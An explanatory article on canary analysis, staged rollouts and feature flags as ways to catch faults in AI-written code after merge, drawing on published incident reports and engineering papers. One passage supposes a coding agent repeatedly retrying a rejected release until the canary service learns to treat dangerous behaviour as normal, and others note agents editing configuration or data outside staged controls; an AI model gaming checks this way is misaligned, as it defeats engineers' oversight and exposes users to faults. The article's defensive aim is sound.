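# Canary releases, feature flags and staged rollout as correction for AI-written changes after merge

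## How a code change reaches users after it is merged

Canary releases, staged rollouts and feature flags are ways to introduce a software change gradually. Engineers give the change to a few machines or users first, watch what happens, and withdraw it if the service gets worse. Companies that run large online services rely on these methods because some faulty changes get past every test and reviewer, and a fault that reaches all users at once can do a lot of damage before anyone understands it.

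The methods are older than AI coding tools, but those tools have made them more important. A growing number of code changes are AI-written, meaning that an AI model drafted most of the change, even if a person later edited or approved it. Many come from coding agents, AI systems that plan, write, test and submit code with little step-by-step direction. People have trouble reading all this code as fast as it arrives. One option would be to read less of it in advance and rely on the release process to find and undo mistakes.

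### From a proposed change to a running service

A company keeps a service's code in a repository, a shared store that also records every earlier version. A programmer or a coding agent edits a copy of the code and submits the edit as a proposal, which GitHub users call a pull request and Meta's engineers call a diff. Automated tests run parts of the edited software on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Another engineer reads the proposal, asks for corrections and eventually approves it. The company then merges the change, which means adding it to the shared code from which it builds the running software.

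A merged code change can reach users with little human work. Clare Liguori, an engineer at Amazon's cloud-computing business, described a typical case in *Automating safe, hands-off deployments*, an article that AWS (2021) later filed with the US standards institute NIST. The merge starts a pipeline, a fixed sequence of automated steps. The pipeline first builds the code into a package that machines can run. Unit tests check one piece of the software at a time, using simulated stand-ins for the other systems it would call. The pipeline then installs the package in several private environments. In two of these, alpha and beta, integration tests use the service as a customer would and call real systems. A third, gamma, copies production (the machines that serve real users) as closely as the team can manage, including its alarms. After these stages, the pipeline releases the package to production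 a portion at a time.

Monitoring is the last step, and it has no fixed end. The service continuously records figures such as response time and the share of requests that fail. If one of them crosses an alarm threshold during a deployment, Amazon's deployment system restores the previous version, often before the engineer on duty has started to look. Nobody normally watches the deployment, and Liguori reports usually forgetting about a change once it has merged and moving on to the next task.

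The code review is therefore the last point at which a person approves the change, and AWS's pipeline blocks any change that no member of the service's team has approved. Besides correctness, the sample review checklist in Liguori's article includes whether existing monitoring will cover the change and whether the team can roll it back without trouble. Because this review is compulsory before the hands-off stages begin, Amazon's good experience with the process is evidence about review and automation together and doesn't show how well the automation would work alone.

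### Deploying and releasing

Deploying a change means installing the new code on production machines, while releasing it means making its behaviour available to users. Octopus Deploy's *The difference between deployments and releases*, a page from a seller of deployment software, makes the same distinction and explains that people traditionally treated the words as synonyms because the two happened at the same time. For many teams, they still do. James Shore's *AoAD2 Practice* chapter on feature flags says that these teams release everything in a branch of their code when they install it.

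A team can separate deploying a change from turning it on by shipping the old and new behaviour in the same package, with a setting that selects between them. The team can then change the setting without replacing the installed program. Google's book on software engineering recommends this approach for all changes. AWS describes the same pattern to its customers, in which a team deploys with the feature turned off, turns it on later, and turns it off again if there is trouble.

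A fault can become dangerous long after the code containing it is deployed. A change can be installed on every production machine for a week and harm almost nobody, because no user's request runs the new code, although the installation itself can fail. The change can then start doing harm on a day when nobody deployed anything, because somebody changed a setting. An engineer who checks only that day's deployments will not find the cause.

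### Why tests and reviewers miss some faults

Google's reliability engineers have seen so many outages follow releases that they now assume any new release may contain bugs (Hilton, 2017, *Reliable releases and rollbacks*). *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in the company's handbook, reports that new programs and new configurations trigger most of Google's incidents.

*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same account as Hilton did nine years earlier. Tests before the merge catch a large fraction of defects, but some appear only under production load, with production data, and against production dependencies (the other services that the changed one relies on). Meta tests new versions on machines that receive copies of real traffic, but its engineers still find it hard to reproduce the scale, the mix of hardware and the load on downstream systems.

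In *Failures and Fixes*, Sillito and Kutomi (2020) analysed thirty incidents, half from interviews with engineers and half from published reports. Ten began with a deployment of code or configuration. The sample leans towards memorable failures, so the proportions mean little, but the cases show how deployments can cause failures. One team changed its database setup and saw nothing wrong until the daily peak, when the database could not keep up and other parts of the service failed in turn. Another team deployed code that wrote more log entries than before and eventually filled the disks. The tests had not run long enough to reveal the problem.

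A third case involved a cache, a store of recently used data. The test environment kept its cache on the local machine, while production used one distributed over many machines. Production had to convert data from the distributed cache back into objects the program could use, and the bug was in the code for this extra step, which the tests never ran.

Charity Majors, a co-founder of the monitoring company Honeycomb, describes a similar case in Increment's *I test in prod* (2019). Honeycomb's engineers tested an operating-system upgrade, wrote a script for it and tried it on internal servers first. In production, the upgraded machines' start-up process collided with scheduled jobs that run on the hour. The engineers had tested start-up during only 50 of the hour's 60 minutes.

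A bigger testing budget would fix some of this, but the number of possible configurations limits how much. A program with thirty independent on-off settings has 2³⁰ configurations, a little over a billion, and a company running a thousand tests a second would need twelve days to try each one once. With forty settings there are 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion, and the same company would need 35 years, even without varying the user's input.

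In *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures*, Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2017) read 119 bug reports from users of the office suite OpenOffice, the content-management system Nuxeo and three add-ons for the programming tool Eclipse. They judged that reasonable testing could not have been expected to find 70% of the faults, most often because there were too many combinations to try. In one report, an OpenOffice user changed a paragraph in the Verdana font to bold italics, and the text inside the brackets disappeared.

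The 70% is a share of the faults that escaped testing, so it doesn't show how many faults the tests had stopped. It also comes from office software, which is not much like a large online service. Still, a company that doubled its testing would probably miss a good part of the faults that escape now.

Even a careful reviewer can miss a defect, because they see the text of a change and not the state of the machines that will run it. One of the incidents in Sillito and Kutomi's collection was a memory leak, in which a program keeps claiming memory that it no longer needs, caused by two defects together. An old defect in a shared framework kept a variable in use after a request had ended, and a new one in a configuration file set a time limit longer than the team intended. During the outage, the engineers noticed that the timing of the configuration change fitted. They read the change but didn't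 see how it could cause the leak, and spent several more hours on memory analysis. Since engineers looking for the cause missed it when they read the right change, a reviewer reading it before the outage had little chance of finding it.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) points weakly in the same direction. Domain experts at Meta re-examined the production incidents that resulted from automatically reviewed changes. They apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, though the footnote reporting this is terse. But those changes had already passed a filter for low risk, which had probably removed the blatant errors that reviewers are good at spotting.

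### Canaries, staged rollouts and feature flags

If some faults will reach production no matter what anyone does beforehand, the remaining option is to limit how many users encounter them and for how long.

A canary is the small part of a service that receives a change first, for a limited time, so that engineers can evaluate the change. They compare the canary's measurements with those of a control group, the machines or users still on the old version, to look for regressions, which are ways the change has made the service worse.

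A staged rollout releases a change to more machines in steps, for example from 1% to 10%, then to half, then to all of them. Before each increase, a person or an automatic system (as at Meta) must check the service's condition. If the result is bad, the rollout stops or the service returns to the previous version, which is called a rollback.

A feature flag is a setting that controls which users get a behaviour. The software reads the setting as it runs, so changing it turns the behaviour on or off for some or all users without anyone having to install anything.

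A canary is a way of judging a change, a staged rollout is a schedule for spreading it, and a feature flag is a switch that turns it on or off. Teams often combine them. A staged rollout commonly starts with a canary, and a flag can create one. In an example from *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017), a game studio turns on a new algorithm for a random 1% of its users, keeps those same users on it, and compares their engagement and revenue with those of the other 99%.

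### A checkout service as an example

Suppose an online shop's checkout service handles 10 million requests a day, or about 116 a second on average. On a normal day, 0.1% of them (about 10,000) fail for reasons such as a dropped connection or a payment provider that does not respond in time. A coding agent then submits a change to this service.

If the shop releases the change to a 1% canary, the new code receives about 100,000 requests a day, or an average of 4,200 an hour, with fewer at night and more in the evening. At the normal error rate, the canary should produce about 100 failures a day, or roughly four an hour. If the change makes one request in five fail, the canary produces about 840 failures in the first hour, far more than the usual four. Releasing the same change to everybody at once would have caused about 83,000 failed requests in that hour.

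A subtler fault is harder to detect. If the change breaks one request in 10,000, the canary adds about ten failures a day to the hundred that would have happened anyway. Full release would add a thousand a day, and each could be a lost sale.

Until recently, a company that releases code this way could assume that a colleague had read each change before it was merged, but that assumption is weakening. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked merged pull requests in open-source AI projects on GitHub and counted a change as reviewed if at least one person other than its author had formally reviewed it. Among the 42 accounts that used automation to submit changes in bulk, the share of changes reviewed fell below 30%. The study selected those accounts by volume, not by proof of AI use, but it also found that human review generally declined as signs of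 AI automation increased.

Meta has deliberately gone further. The system that Adams and colleagues describe lets changes from approved automated sources merge without requiring human review. It relies instead on a risk score, a language model that examines the code, and, for some sources, a record free of recent incidents. A person can still reject a change during a short delay before the merge.

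Suppose nobody reads the agent's change to the checkout service closely. The tests pass, the change merges, the pipeline builds and deploys it, and the canary starts to receive its 4,200 requests an hour. Can correction from that point on replace the close reading that a reviewer used to do?

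## Canary analysis: comparing the new version with the old

Google defines canarying as a partial, temporary deployment of a change together with an evaluation of it. A team that sends a change to 1% of its machines and never looks at the results has limited the damage a fault can do, but it hasn't run a canary. The time limit matters because a person or program must decide at the end whether the change should go further. The quality of that decision matters a lot for the coding agent's checkout change, which nobody has read closely.

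### Pre-production tests and A/B tests

A pre-production test has the same aim as a canary and puts no customer at risk, but engineers have to supply the requests. They can generate artificial ones, but according to Google's engineers, these exercise most of a program's code while badly reproducing its state, meaning caches, cookies and anything else that earlier requests leave behind. Checkout services are especially hard to test this way because artificial orders can trigger real calls to card companies, which then charge real customers. Blocking off the payment code prevents this but leaves that code untested.

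Another way is to send the new version copies of real requests and discard its answers. The requests are realistic, but copying them can distort the measurement. If the old and new versions share a cache, for example, whichever handles a request second can use the cached data and looks faster than it is. A canary gives better evidence because the new version's answers go to customers, but any fault it finds also affects those customers.

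An A/B test also splits users at random between two versions and uses much the same statistics, but its purpose is different. A shop would run an A/B test to learn whether a one-page checkout sells more than a three-page one, and a canary to learn whether the new checkout is broken. *Canary Release* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, recommends keeping the two separate, partly because an A/B test can need days of data, while a canary should finish in minutes or hours.

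### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose the checkout service runs on 300 identical machines. The release system installs the agent's change on three of them, which then receive 1% of the traffic, about 4,200 requests an hour. Any large fleet contains a few odd machines, perhaps overloaded or on a slow part of the network, and one of these in a canary of three can make a good change look bad. A bigger canary would reduce the effect of one odd machine, but would expose more customers to any fault in the change.

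The other 297 machines are the control group. Both groups need the same mix of requests, so the system assigns customers to them at random. If the canary received only customers on mobile phones, nobody could separate the effect of the change from the effect of the phones.

Next, the monitoring system records measurements for each group separately. Suppose the canary receives 1% of traffic and the change raises its error rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. The rate for the whole service rises only to 0.104%, a difference too small to notice on a graph. The measurements should also cover only the time since the canary started. If the graph shows errors over the past hour and the canary is 30 minutes old, half of that hour came before the change.

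A health check then passes or fails the canary based on this measurement. In an hour, the canary's share of traffic would normally produce about four errors, but the faulty change produces about 21. The shop might fail any canary with 12 or more. If errors arrive independently and at a steady rate, a healthy change will reach 12 about once in 780 hourly checks and be stopped by a false alarm. The faulty change will stay below 12 about once in 70 checks and be let through, which is called a miss.

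The shop could lower the limit to eight errors. It would then miss the fault only about once in 2,300 checks, but it would stop a healthy change about once in 16. For a given amount of traffic, the shop can reduce one kind of mistake only by accepting more of the other. Real errors tend to come in bunches, for example when a payment provider stalls for a minute, so false alarms are more common in practice than calculated here.

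Finally, the release system acts on the verdict by widening the release, pausing it for human review, or rolling it back. If it rolls the faulty change back after an hour, the change will have caused about 17 extra failed requests. Releasing it to everyone would have caused about 1,700 in the same time.

None of these steps requires anyone to understand the code. The comparison works the same way whether a person or a coding agent wrote the change, which is a large part of its appeal as a substitute for review.

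### Why the control group should run at the same time

Comparing the canary with a control group is more reliable than setting a fixed limit on its error rate, because a bad hour at the payment provider affects both groups alike. On an ordinary day, a limit of 0.3% would catch the faulty checkout change. But if the payment provider had a bad hour and 0.4% of requests failed on every machine, that limit would stop every change, good or bad. Raising it to 1% would avoid this, but would also let the faulty change pass with an error rate of 0.5%.

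At Meta, KL and colleagues found that comparing the new version with the old works better than fixed limits for slow regressions and for measurements that depend on traffic, since both versions go through the same daily cycles and sudden spikes. They still use fixed limits to catch gross failures in measurements that are normally steady.

The shop could also replace the software on all 300 machines and compare the hour after the change with the hour before. It would gather evidence faster, at about 35 errors a minute instead of seven. But every customer would be using the new version in the meantime, and the shop would blame the new version for the effects of anything else that changed between the two hours. Google's engineers give the example of a Monday release, where this method can mean comparing a working day with a weekend.

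One weakness of a simultaneous control group is that the change may affect it too. The canary and the control usually share databases and networks, so if the new checkout code sends slow queries to a shared database, all 300 machines slow down together and the comparison shows no difference. The canary might also save a malformed shopping basket. If an old-version machine then fails while handling that customer's next request, the error counts against the control. Google's engineers therefore advise keeping some absolute limits alongside the comparison.

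### From measurements to a verdict

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the system Google used at the time to evaluate hundreds of thousands of production changes a day. The service only observes, while a separate rollout tool installs the change on the canary machines, gets a verdict from the service, and acts on it. The service needs at least five minutes of data. It runs a set of checks, such as whether the canary crashes significantly more often than the control, and a single failed check fails the change. The designers left out confidence scores because each rollout tool would have needed its own rules for interpreting them.

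Teams at Google could use the service without configuring it. It chose suitable measurements automatically and learned from a program's earlier releases which differences were normal. If a check usually failed during that program's releases, the service ignored the failure. This made the service easy to adopt, but an engineer who kept retrying a rejected change could train it to treat dangerous behaviour as normal. Davidovič and Beyer expected this risk to shrink as engineers came to trust the service and investigate the failures it reported, though they also described incidents in which people ignored a fail verdict and released broken software. A coding agent with permission to retry releases could probably train the service to accept dangerous behaviour faster than a person could, unless somebody limited its attempts.

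Netflix developed a different system, Kayenta, and released it with Google as open-source software in 2018. Kaul and Phillips describe its usual arrangement in *Introducing Kayenta*. Three canary machines run the new version, three freshly started baseline machines run the old one, and the rest of production carries on as before. The canary machines are also newly started, so they have empty caches and often run slowly at first. Comparing them with machines that have been running for weeks would be unfair to the new version. CloudKitchens, which runs kitchens for delivery restaurants, uses the same arrangement, according to its *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*.

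The disadvantage is a smaller control group. Three baseline machines in the checkout service would have about four errors an hour, and could easily have two or seven by chance. The 297 production machines would have about 410, so they would give a much more precise estimate of the normal rate.

By default, Kayenta uses the Mann–Whitney U test, which counts how often a reading from one group exceeds a reading from the other. Suppose four one-minute readings of response time on the old version are 200, 210, 220 and 230 milliseconds, and four on the new version are 215, 240, 250 and 260. The new reading is higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs of a new and an old reading, so U is 14. If the two versions were equally fast, U would average 8. Four old and four new readings can fall into 70 different orders, and U is 14 or more in four of them, so chance alone would give a U this high about 6%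 of the time.

Only the order of the readings matters, so changing the 260 to 5,000 would not affect U. This means that one extreme reading has little effect on the test, but also that the test can miss a fault that makes a few readings extremely slow and leaves the rest unchanged.

Kayenta's default rule requires stronger evidence than this. According to *How canary judgment works*, part of the manual for Spinnaker, the release tool that includes Kayenta, the program first estimates the typical difference between the versions as the median of all the paired differences, which is 30 milliseconds in this example. It then calculates a 98% confidence interval, and the whole interval must lie further from zero than a quarter of the estimate, or 7.5 milliseconds here. A team can also set Kayenta to ignore any rise below a certain size.

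In one of the manual's examples, response time rises by 23%, which is more than the 20% the team allows, but the canary still passes. This happens because the readings vary so much that the interval is too wide to rule out chance. A pass can therefore mean either that the new version is fine or that the data were too noisy to show a problem.

Kayenta combines the results for all measurements into a score from 0 to 100. If the measurements are all in one group, the score is the percentage that passed. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with a three-hour canary and a verdict every hour, with at least 50 readings of each measurement for each verdict. A score below 75 fails the change immediately, and the last score must be at least 95 for the change to pass.

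These settings can hide an obvious fault. Suppose the shop tracks 20 measurements in one group, and the agent's change damages only the error rate. The other 19 pass, the score is 95, and Kayenta promotes the change. To prevent this, a team can mark a measurement as critical, so that a bad enough result on it sets the whole score to zero. But the team has to know in advance which measurements are critical for that service.

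### Checking early without extra false alarms

Three hours is a long time to leave a serious fault running. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) report in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* that Netflix developers repeated Kayenta's Mann–Whitney test as data came in, hoping to catch problems early. The test keeps to its stated error rate only if developers run it once, because each extra run gives random noise another chance to cross the significance threshold.

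Lindon and colleagues measured the effect of repeated testing by simulating 100 canaries in which the two versions were identical. They tested after every new pair of readings, up to 5,000 pairs. This produced 57 false alarms, whereas testing each canary once at the same significance level would have produced about five.

Their solution is a sequential test, which allows repeated looks from the start by requiring stronger evidence at each one. It raised no false alarms in the same simulation, but it needs more data. After 1,000 readings, the single-use version estimates the share of readings below any given value to within about 4 percentage points. The sequential version has a margin of about 9 points and needs roughly four times as many readings to match the single-use version.

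When a failure is obvious and the service is busy, the extra data takes very little time to collect. In one Netflix canary, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the sequential test detected it in 11 seconds. In another, videos took slightly longer to start, and the test detected the delay in 65 seconds. The older approach would have needed half an hour or more. Both are successes that Netflix chose to publish, and both involved measurements that arrive very quickly. The checkout canary handles only about 70 requests a minute and, even with the fault, produces one error every three minutes or so, so no test could detect the fault from those errors in seconds.

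### Health checks at Meta

Meta runs thousands of services with different metrics and release processes, and it wants each service's owners to be able to write their own health checks. Its Service Health Checker, which KL and colleagues described in August 2026, therefore builds each check from a query template, a threshold and a rule about rollout phases.

The query template specifies a measurement but leaves the machines blank. For example, the owner of a checkout service could write a query for the request error rate, and the release system would fill in the machines at each phase. It would start with a few canary machines and a matching control group, and later perhaps use a whole region. The owner does not need to know how the rollout will proceed. KL and colleagues consider leaving the machines blank the most consequential decision in the design, because it lets the same check work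 with many different release systems.

The threshold can be a fixed limit, a comparison with the control group, or both. The owner can also allow a fraction of readings to fall outside the limit and decide what happens if data are missing. In one example, KL and colleagues set a fixed limit of 1% on errors for a service that promises 99% reliability. The faulty checkout change, with an error rate of 0.5%, would pass that check, but a comparison with the control group could catch it.

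The phase rule determines which phases a check applies to. Some measurements mean little before production because there is too little traffic, and others are too noisy on the smallest canaries. Skipping a check in those phases prevents false alarms, but it also lets changes pass through them without that check.

Every code or configuration change on its way to Meta's production machines must pass through this system. If a change fails, most release pipelines restore the previous version, while some pause and call an engineer. The system also runs checks from other services, using past correlations to work out which services depend closely on one another. A change to the checkout could therefore fail because of a check on the shared database. This partly makes up for the weakness of comparing two groups that share the same database.

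### How often the verdicts are wrong

A team can test a canary system for false alarms and missed faults before relying on it. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley (2019) recommend comparing a version with an identical copy of itself, where any fail verdict must be a false alarm. They also recommend testing a version known to be bad, which the system should reject. The second test is limited because engineers can only plant faults they have thought of.

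At Meta, false alarms became the main drawback of running health checks. Each one holds up a healthy release and the releases queued behind it, and takes up an engineer's time. After enough of them, engineers stop investigating or try to get rid of the check. Some false alarms came from limits that were too tight or canaries that were too small, and others from trouble in services outside the team's control. Checks also went out of date because the services changed daily.

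Meta responded by recording what happened after each verdict, such as whether an engineer dismissed the alarm or the team tried the same change again, and using this to label alarms as true or false. Check owners could see which of their checks performed badly and test a revised version on 30 days of past data before using it. Over one year, the company-wide false-positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers then classified 500 randomly chosen failures and found that the official figure was too low by only 0.5%.

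KL and colleagues do not say what the 2.7% is a percentage of. It could be the share of healthy deployments that are wrongly flagged, which is how Datadog, a monitoring software company, defines a false-positive rate, or the share of fail verdicts that are wrong. Suppose a company makes 10,000 deployments, 100 of them are faulty, and its checks catch all 100. Under Datadog's definition there would be 267 false alarms, so most fail verdicts would be wrong, while under the other there would be about three. Meta checked the figure by reviewing 500 failures, which suggests the second meaning, since a sample of failures can only show what share of failures were false.

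The improvement also doesn't show how many bad changes get through. A company can reduce false alarms simply by loosening its limits, even to the point where the checks catch nothing. KL and colleagues know this, and Meta estimates how many real regressions each check catches. But they publish no company-wide figure, so readers can't tell whether the checks still catch as many as before.

Most service owners at Meta never changed the default check that each new service starts with, so it became the most common check in production. Meta's defaults cover processor and memory use, crashes and errors. KL and colleagues found that improving these defaults did more good overall than helping individual owners write better checks. If a company relies on health checks instead of close review, many of its AI-written changes will probably get only generic checks like these.

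Published figures on misses are scarcer. *Gandalf* (2020), a paper on Microsoft's system for monitoring releases across its Azure cloud, reports 92.4% precision and 100% recall for one large class of rollouts. Precision is the share of alarms that were justified, so about one alarm in 13 was false. Recall is the share of bad rollouts that the system caught. Microsoft's evidence for the 100% is that bad rollouts caused no high-impact outages in Azure's computing service. The system could have missed smaller faults without lowering that figure.

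In 2019, Davidovich of the navigation app Waze and Chamley of Google's cloud business reported that Waze expected canary releases to prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users would notice. They did not explain how Waze made this estimate, which predates coding agents. The figure is also a share of all incidents, including those that no release caused, so it doesn't show what fraction of faulty changes a canary would stop.

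## Staged rollout: widening exposure in steps

A change can pass its canary and still be faulty, so large services rarely go straight from 1% of users to all of them. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes a typical sequence for a new server program. Engineers install it on a few machines in one datacenter and observe it for a set period. If they see no problems, they install it on every machine in that datacenter, observe it again, and then install it worldwide.

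Each of these steps is called a stage, and its bake time is how long a change must stay there before the rollout may widen. Exposure is the number of requests, users or machines the change has reached so far. It grows with the size of each stage and its bake time.

The rollout also needs a condition for widening. At Amazon, the team's alarms must stay off for the whole bake time, and enough requests must arrive, for example at least 100 to a particular function. Without the minimum number of requests, a change released when traffic is low could pass because hardly anyone had used it. The pipeline also doesn't start a new stage while an alarm is active, because another deployment could make an existing incident worse.

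### Amazon's schedule and Vercel's

Clare Liguori's article for AWS describes a typical rollout schedule from 2020, when Amazon's cloud had 24 regions. A region is a geographic area with its own datacenters, which Amazon groups into availability zones so that one zone can fail without affecting the others.

| Wave | Where the change goes | Minimum bake time afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One region with little traffic | 12 hours |
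| 2 | One region with a lot of traffic | 2 to 4 hours |
| 3 | Three regions | 2 to 4 hours |
| 4 | Up to 12 regions | 2 to 4 hours |
| 5 | All remaining regions | 2 to 4 hours |

Every wave begins with a single machine, or a similarly small unit, that handles at most 10% of the requests in its region or zone. After at least an hour, the pipeline starts replacing the software on the other machines, usually no more than a third of them at a time, and never in two zones of the same region at once. The first region has little traffic so that a bad change harms few customers, and the second is busy so that customers are likely to use all the new code.

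These minimum waits add up to only about a day, but Liguori says the whole rollout takes four or five business days. Extra bake time for individual zones explains some of the difference. Much of the rest probably comes from blocking new deployments at night, on weekends and holidays and, for many teams, on Fridays and in the late afternoon. Engineers take longer to respond at those times if the automatic rollback isn't enough.

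Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, moves faster. It shows a new feature to the developer who built it and then to the internal team. The feature then goes to 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users for six hours each, so it reaches everyone a day after the first customers see it. Vercel's *Rolling out a new feature* describes a two-day rollout of a redesigned checkout, with six hours at 5%, six at 10%, twelve at 25% and 24 at 50%. In a Vercel example for deployments of new code, the rollout stays at 10% for five minutes and 50% for ten minutes before everyone gets the new version.

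Vercel's example commands set percentages and durations but no health check, so the change spreads to more users when the time is up unless somebody stops it. That can work if an engineer is watching. If nobody has read the code or is watching the measurements, a harmful change still reaches all users, only later.

### How much harm the stages prevent

Suppose the coding agent's change breaks every checkout request. About 6,900 requests would fail each minute at full exposure, compared with about 69 at 1%. If the shop needs ten minutes to notice the fault and roll the change back, a 1% rollout reduces the total from about 69,000 failed requests to about 690. Because the shop assigns customers to the canary rather than individual requests, 1% of customers would be unable to buy anything and the rest would be unaffected.

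A fault at 1% exposure does 100 times less damage per minute than it would at full exposure, but the total also depends on how long it runs. If it goes unnoticed for 100 minutes at 1%, it does as much damage as it would in one minute at full exposure. Subtle faults can take longer to show up in a small stage because it produces less evidence per minute.

Most of the exposure also comes late. If the shop followed Vercel's two-day schedule, the new code would handle about 125,000 requests in the first stage, 250,000 in the second, 1.25 million in the third and 5 million in the fourth. A change that breaks one request in 10,000 would cause about 12 failures in the first stage and 500 in the last. Staging the rollout prevents many failures only if the shop catches the fault in an early stage.

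### What the waiting costs

On Amazon's schedule, even a one-line improvement to the checkout would take most of a week to reach every customer. The next set of changes can start as soon as the previous set leaves the first step, so several sets are in production at different stages. KL and colleagues explain that at Meta some regressions show only after hours of traffic, but a rollout can't wait indefinitely because other deployments are queued behind it and an engineer is waiting for the result.

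Waiting also keeps the old and new versions running side by side for longer, so machines still on the old version have more time to fail on baskets saved by the new checkout. Amazon tests for this problem before production by running one updated machine among old ones for 30 minutes or an hour.

Mixed versions contributed to an outage of Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that delivers web traffic, on 29 October 2025. According to *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026), two versions of the control system processed valid customer settings into a form that triggered a dormant defect, a released fault that has no effect until particular conditions occur. The outage lasted eight and a half hours, even though Azure used staged rollouts.

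For an urgent repair, Amazon shortens the bake time but increases scrutiny. Principal engineers must be involved, very experienced developers review the code and its risks, and people actively watch the deployment. Amazon evidently treats careful review and waiting as partial substitutes, though even a change with the full bake time needs an ordinary review.

### Choosing who gets the change first

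A random 1% of users is a good first stage for finding faults that many kinds of customer can trigger, because it includes people from every region and machines of every type. It is a poor test of load, because if the new checkout makes twice as many database queries, 1% of customers will add only 1% to the database's work. Releasing the change to a whole region would put the full load on that region's database, but it wouldn't reveal a fault in another country's tax rules. Catching a fault that occurs only on older processors requires a stage that includes some older machines.

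Small stages can also miss the affected customers. Suppose a fault affects only 200 of the shop's customers, who pay with an unusual kind of gift card. A random 1% of customers has a 13% chance of including none of them, and if only 50 are affected, the chance is 61%. A stage made up of one region will miss them if they all live somewhere else. Even if the stage includes some of them, the fault will appear only if they buy something before the stage ends.

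The method of choosing users can exclude a group by accident. Vercel's checkout example assigns people by user ID, and anyone without an ID gets a fallback version. If the shop makes the old checkout the fallback, customers who buy without logging in will stay on it throughout the rollout, so a fault that affects only them can't appear at any rollout percentage. They may all get the new checkout at once when the shop later removes the old code.

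Cloudflare (2026), which carries traffic for other companies' websites, releases changes to one of its main systems to free customers first. This protects paying customers from obvious faults, but it will probably miss faults in features that only paying customers use. The first stage that best limits harm is often poor at finding faults, which is why Amazon follows its quiet region with a busy one.

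### Two updates that skipped the stages

A staged rollout can only limit the harm from changes that go through it. Some companies built careful rollouts for code but let configuration and data changes take a faster path.

The security company CrowdStrike released some updates in stages but not others. Its Falcon program watches computers for signs of attack, and part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions of the program went first to the company's own computers, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike did not stage the release of files describing new attack behaviour. It classed them as configuration data and released them relying on earlier tests, an automatic validator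 and the success of previous files.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a version of the program released that February, which defined one type of detection rule with 21 fields but supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The first four rules of this type accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read the missing value, and the rules worked normally in production. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. The validator approved it because it was written to expect 21 values. Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing one.

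CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. KL and colleagues put the number of computers it crashed at 8.5 million, more than 100,000 for each minute the file was available. It took ten days for about 99% of the usual number of computers to come back online.

The staged rollout in February had little chance of finding this fault, since no rule yet used the 21st field. A staged rollout of the July file would almost certainly have found it, because a computer that received the file crashed the next time Windows reported a certain kind of communication between programs. But a first stage of 1% would have been much too large, crashing about 85,000 computers. CrowdStrike has since added a canary stage for these files, followed by increasingly wide groups with bake time between them, and lets customers decide when and where to accept the files.

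The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025 began with a gradual rollout of new permissions across a group of databases (Cloudflare, 2025). Every five minutes, a query on those databases produced a file for the machine-learning model that detects bots, and Cloudflare sent the file to its entire network. On a database with the new permissions, the query returned duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 features, which are the traits the model uses to recognise a bot, and the software that read the file had a limit of 200. The duplicates pushed the file over that limit, and the software crashed instead of handling the error.

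The gradual database update made the cause harder to find. Each new file was good or bad depending on which database had run the query, so the whole network kept failing and recovering, and engineers at first suspected an attack. Customers first saw errors at 11:28 UTC. Engineers later distributed an older version of the file, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

Both companies had a reason to hurry, since attackers change their methods quickly. But finding either fault did not require days of bake time. One of Cloudflare's automated tests detected the problem three minutes after the first customer errors. If Cloudflare had tried each file on a few machines for ten minutes, it would probably have caught the bad one, though its bot detection would have been slightly less current.

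Cloudflare's first published list of repairs didn't include staged rollout of configuration changes. On 5 December, another configuration change reached the whole network within seconds and disrupted 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare then made controlled rollouts of configuration its top priority. In May 2026 it announced Snapstone, a system that packages a configuration change, releases it in steps, monitors the network and reverses the change automatically if there is trouble. Cloudflare's software now also tries to keep using the last good file when it can't read a new one.

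Cloudflare also now has AI reviewers check all its code against written engineering rules before merge and request extra human review when something breaks them. The company believes these rules would have stopped the faulty code behind both outages from merging.

### Agents that edit configuration and data

Suppose the shop asks its coding agent to make the checkout accept a new type of payment card. The agent might change the code, edit a configuration file that lists the accepted cards, or run a script that updates the database. So far, the shop uses its canary and stages only for code, so the other two kinds of change would skip them. If all 300 machines reload the configuration every minute, a bad edit reaches every customer within a minute and leaves no unchanged machines to serve as a control group.

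Vercel argues that a company can give agents real power without expecting them to be right every time, because Vercel keeps every deployment and can quickly return to an earlier one. This is reasonable for deployments, but returning to an earlier one won't restore a database row that an agent has deleted. Coding agents can also use Vercel's flag tool to run staged rollouts, but a flag change reaches every region within milliseconds, so the release is gradual only if the agent, or somebody limiting its permissions, chooses a staged rollout.

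Released code can also change data without rolling out those changes in stages. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an automated task that was supposed to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. Because of a bug in its request, the task received a list of every customer's blocks and started deleting them all. Cloudflare's network applied each deletion immediately.

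The task first ran ten minutes after its deployment finished, so a health check during the deployment would have detected nothing. Code review and testing had also missed the bug. The task worked through the list gradually, which limited the damage. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had removed about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks. At that rate it would have removed them all in a little over three hours.

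The remedy for configuration is fairly simple. Amazon sends settings and feature flags through separate pipelines with the same staged deployment and automatic rollback as code, and Meta requires every configuration change to pass its health checks. The shop could give its agent permission to submit changes to such a pipeline but not to edit production settings directly.

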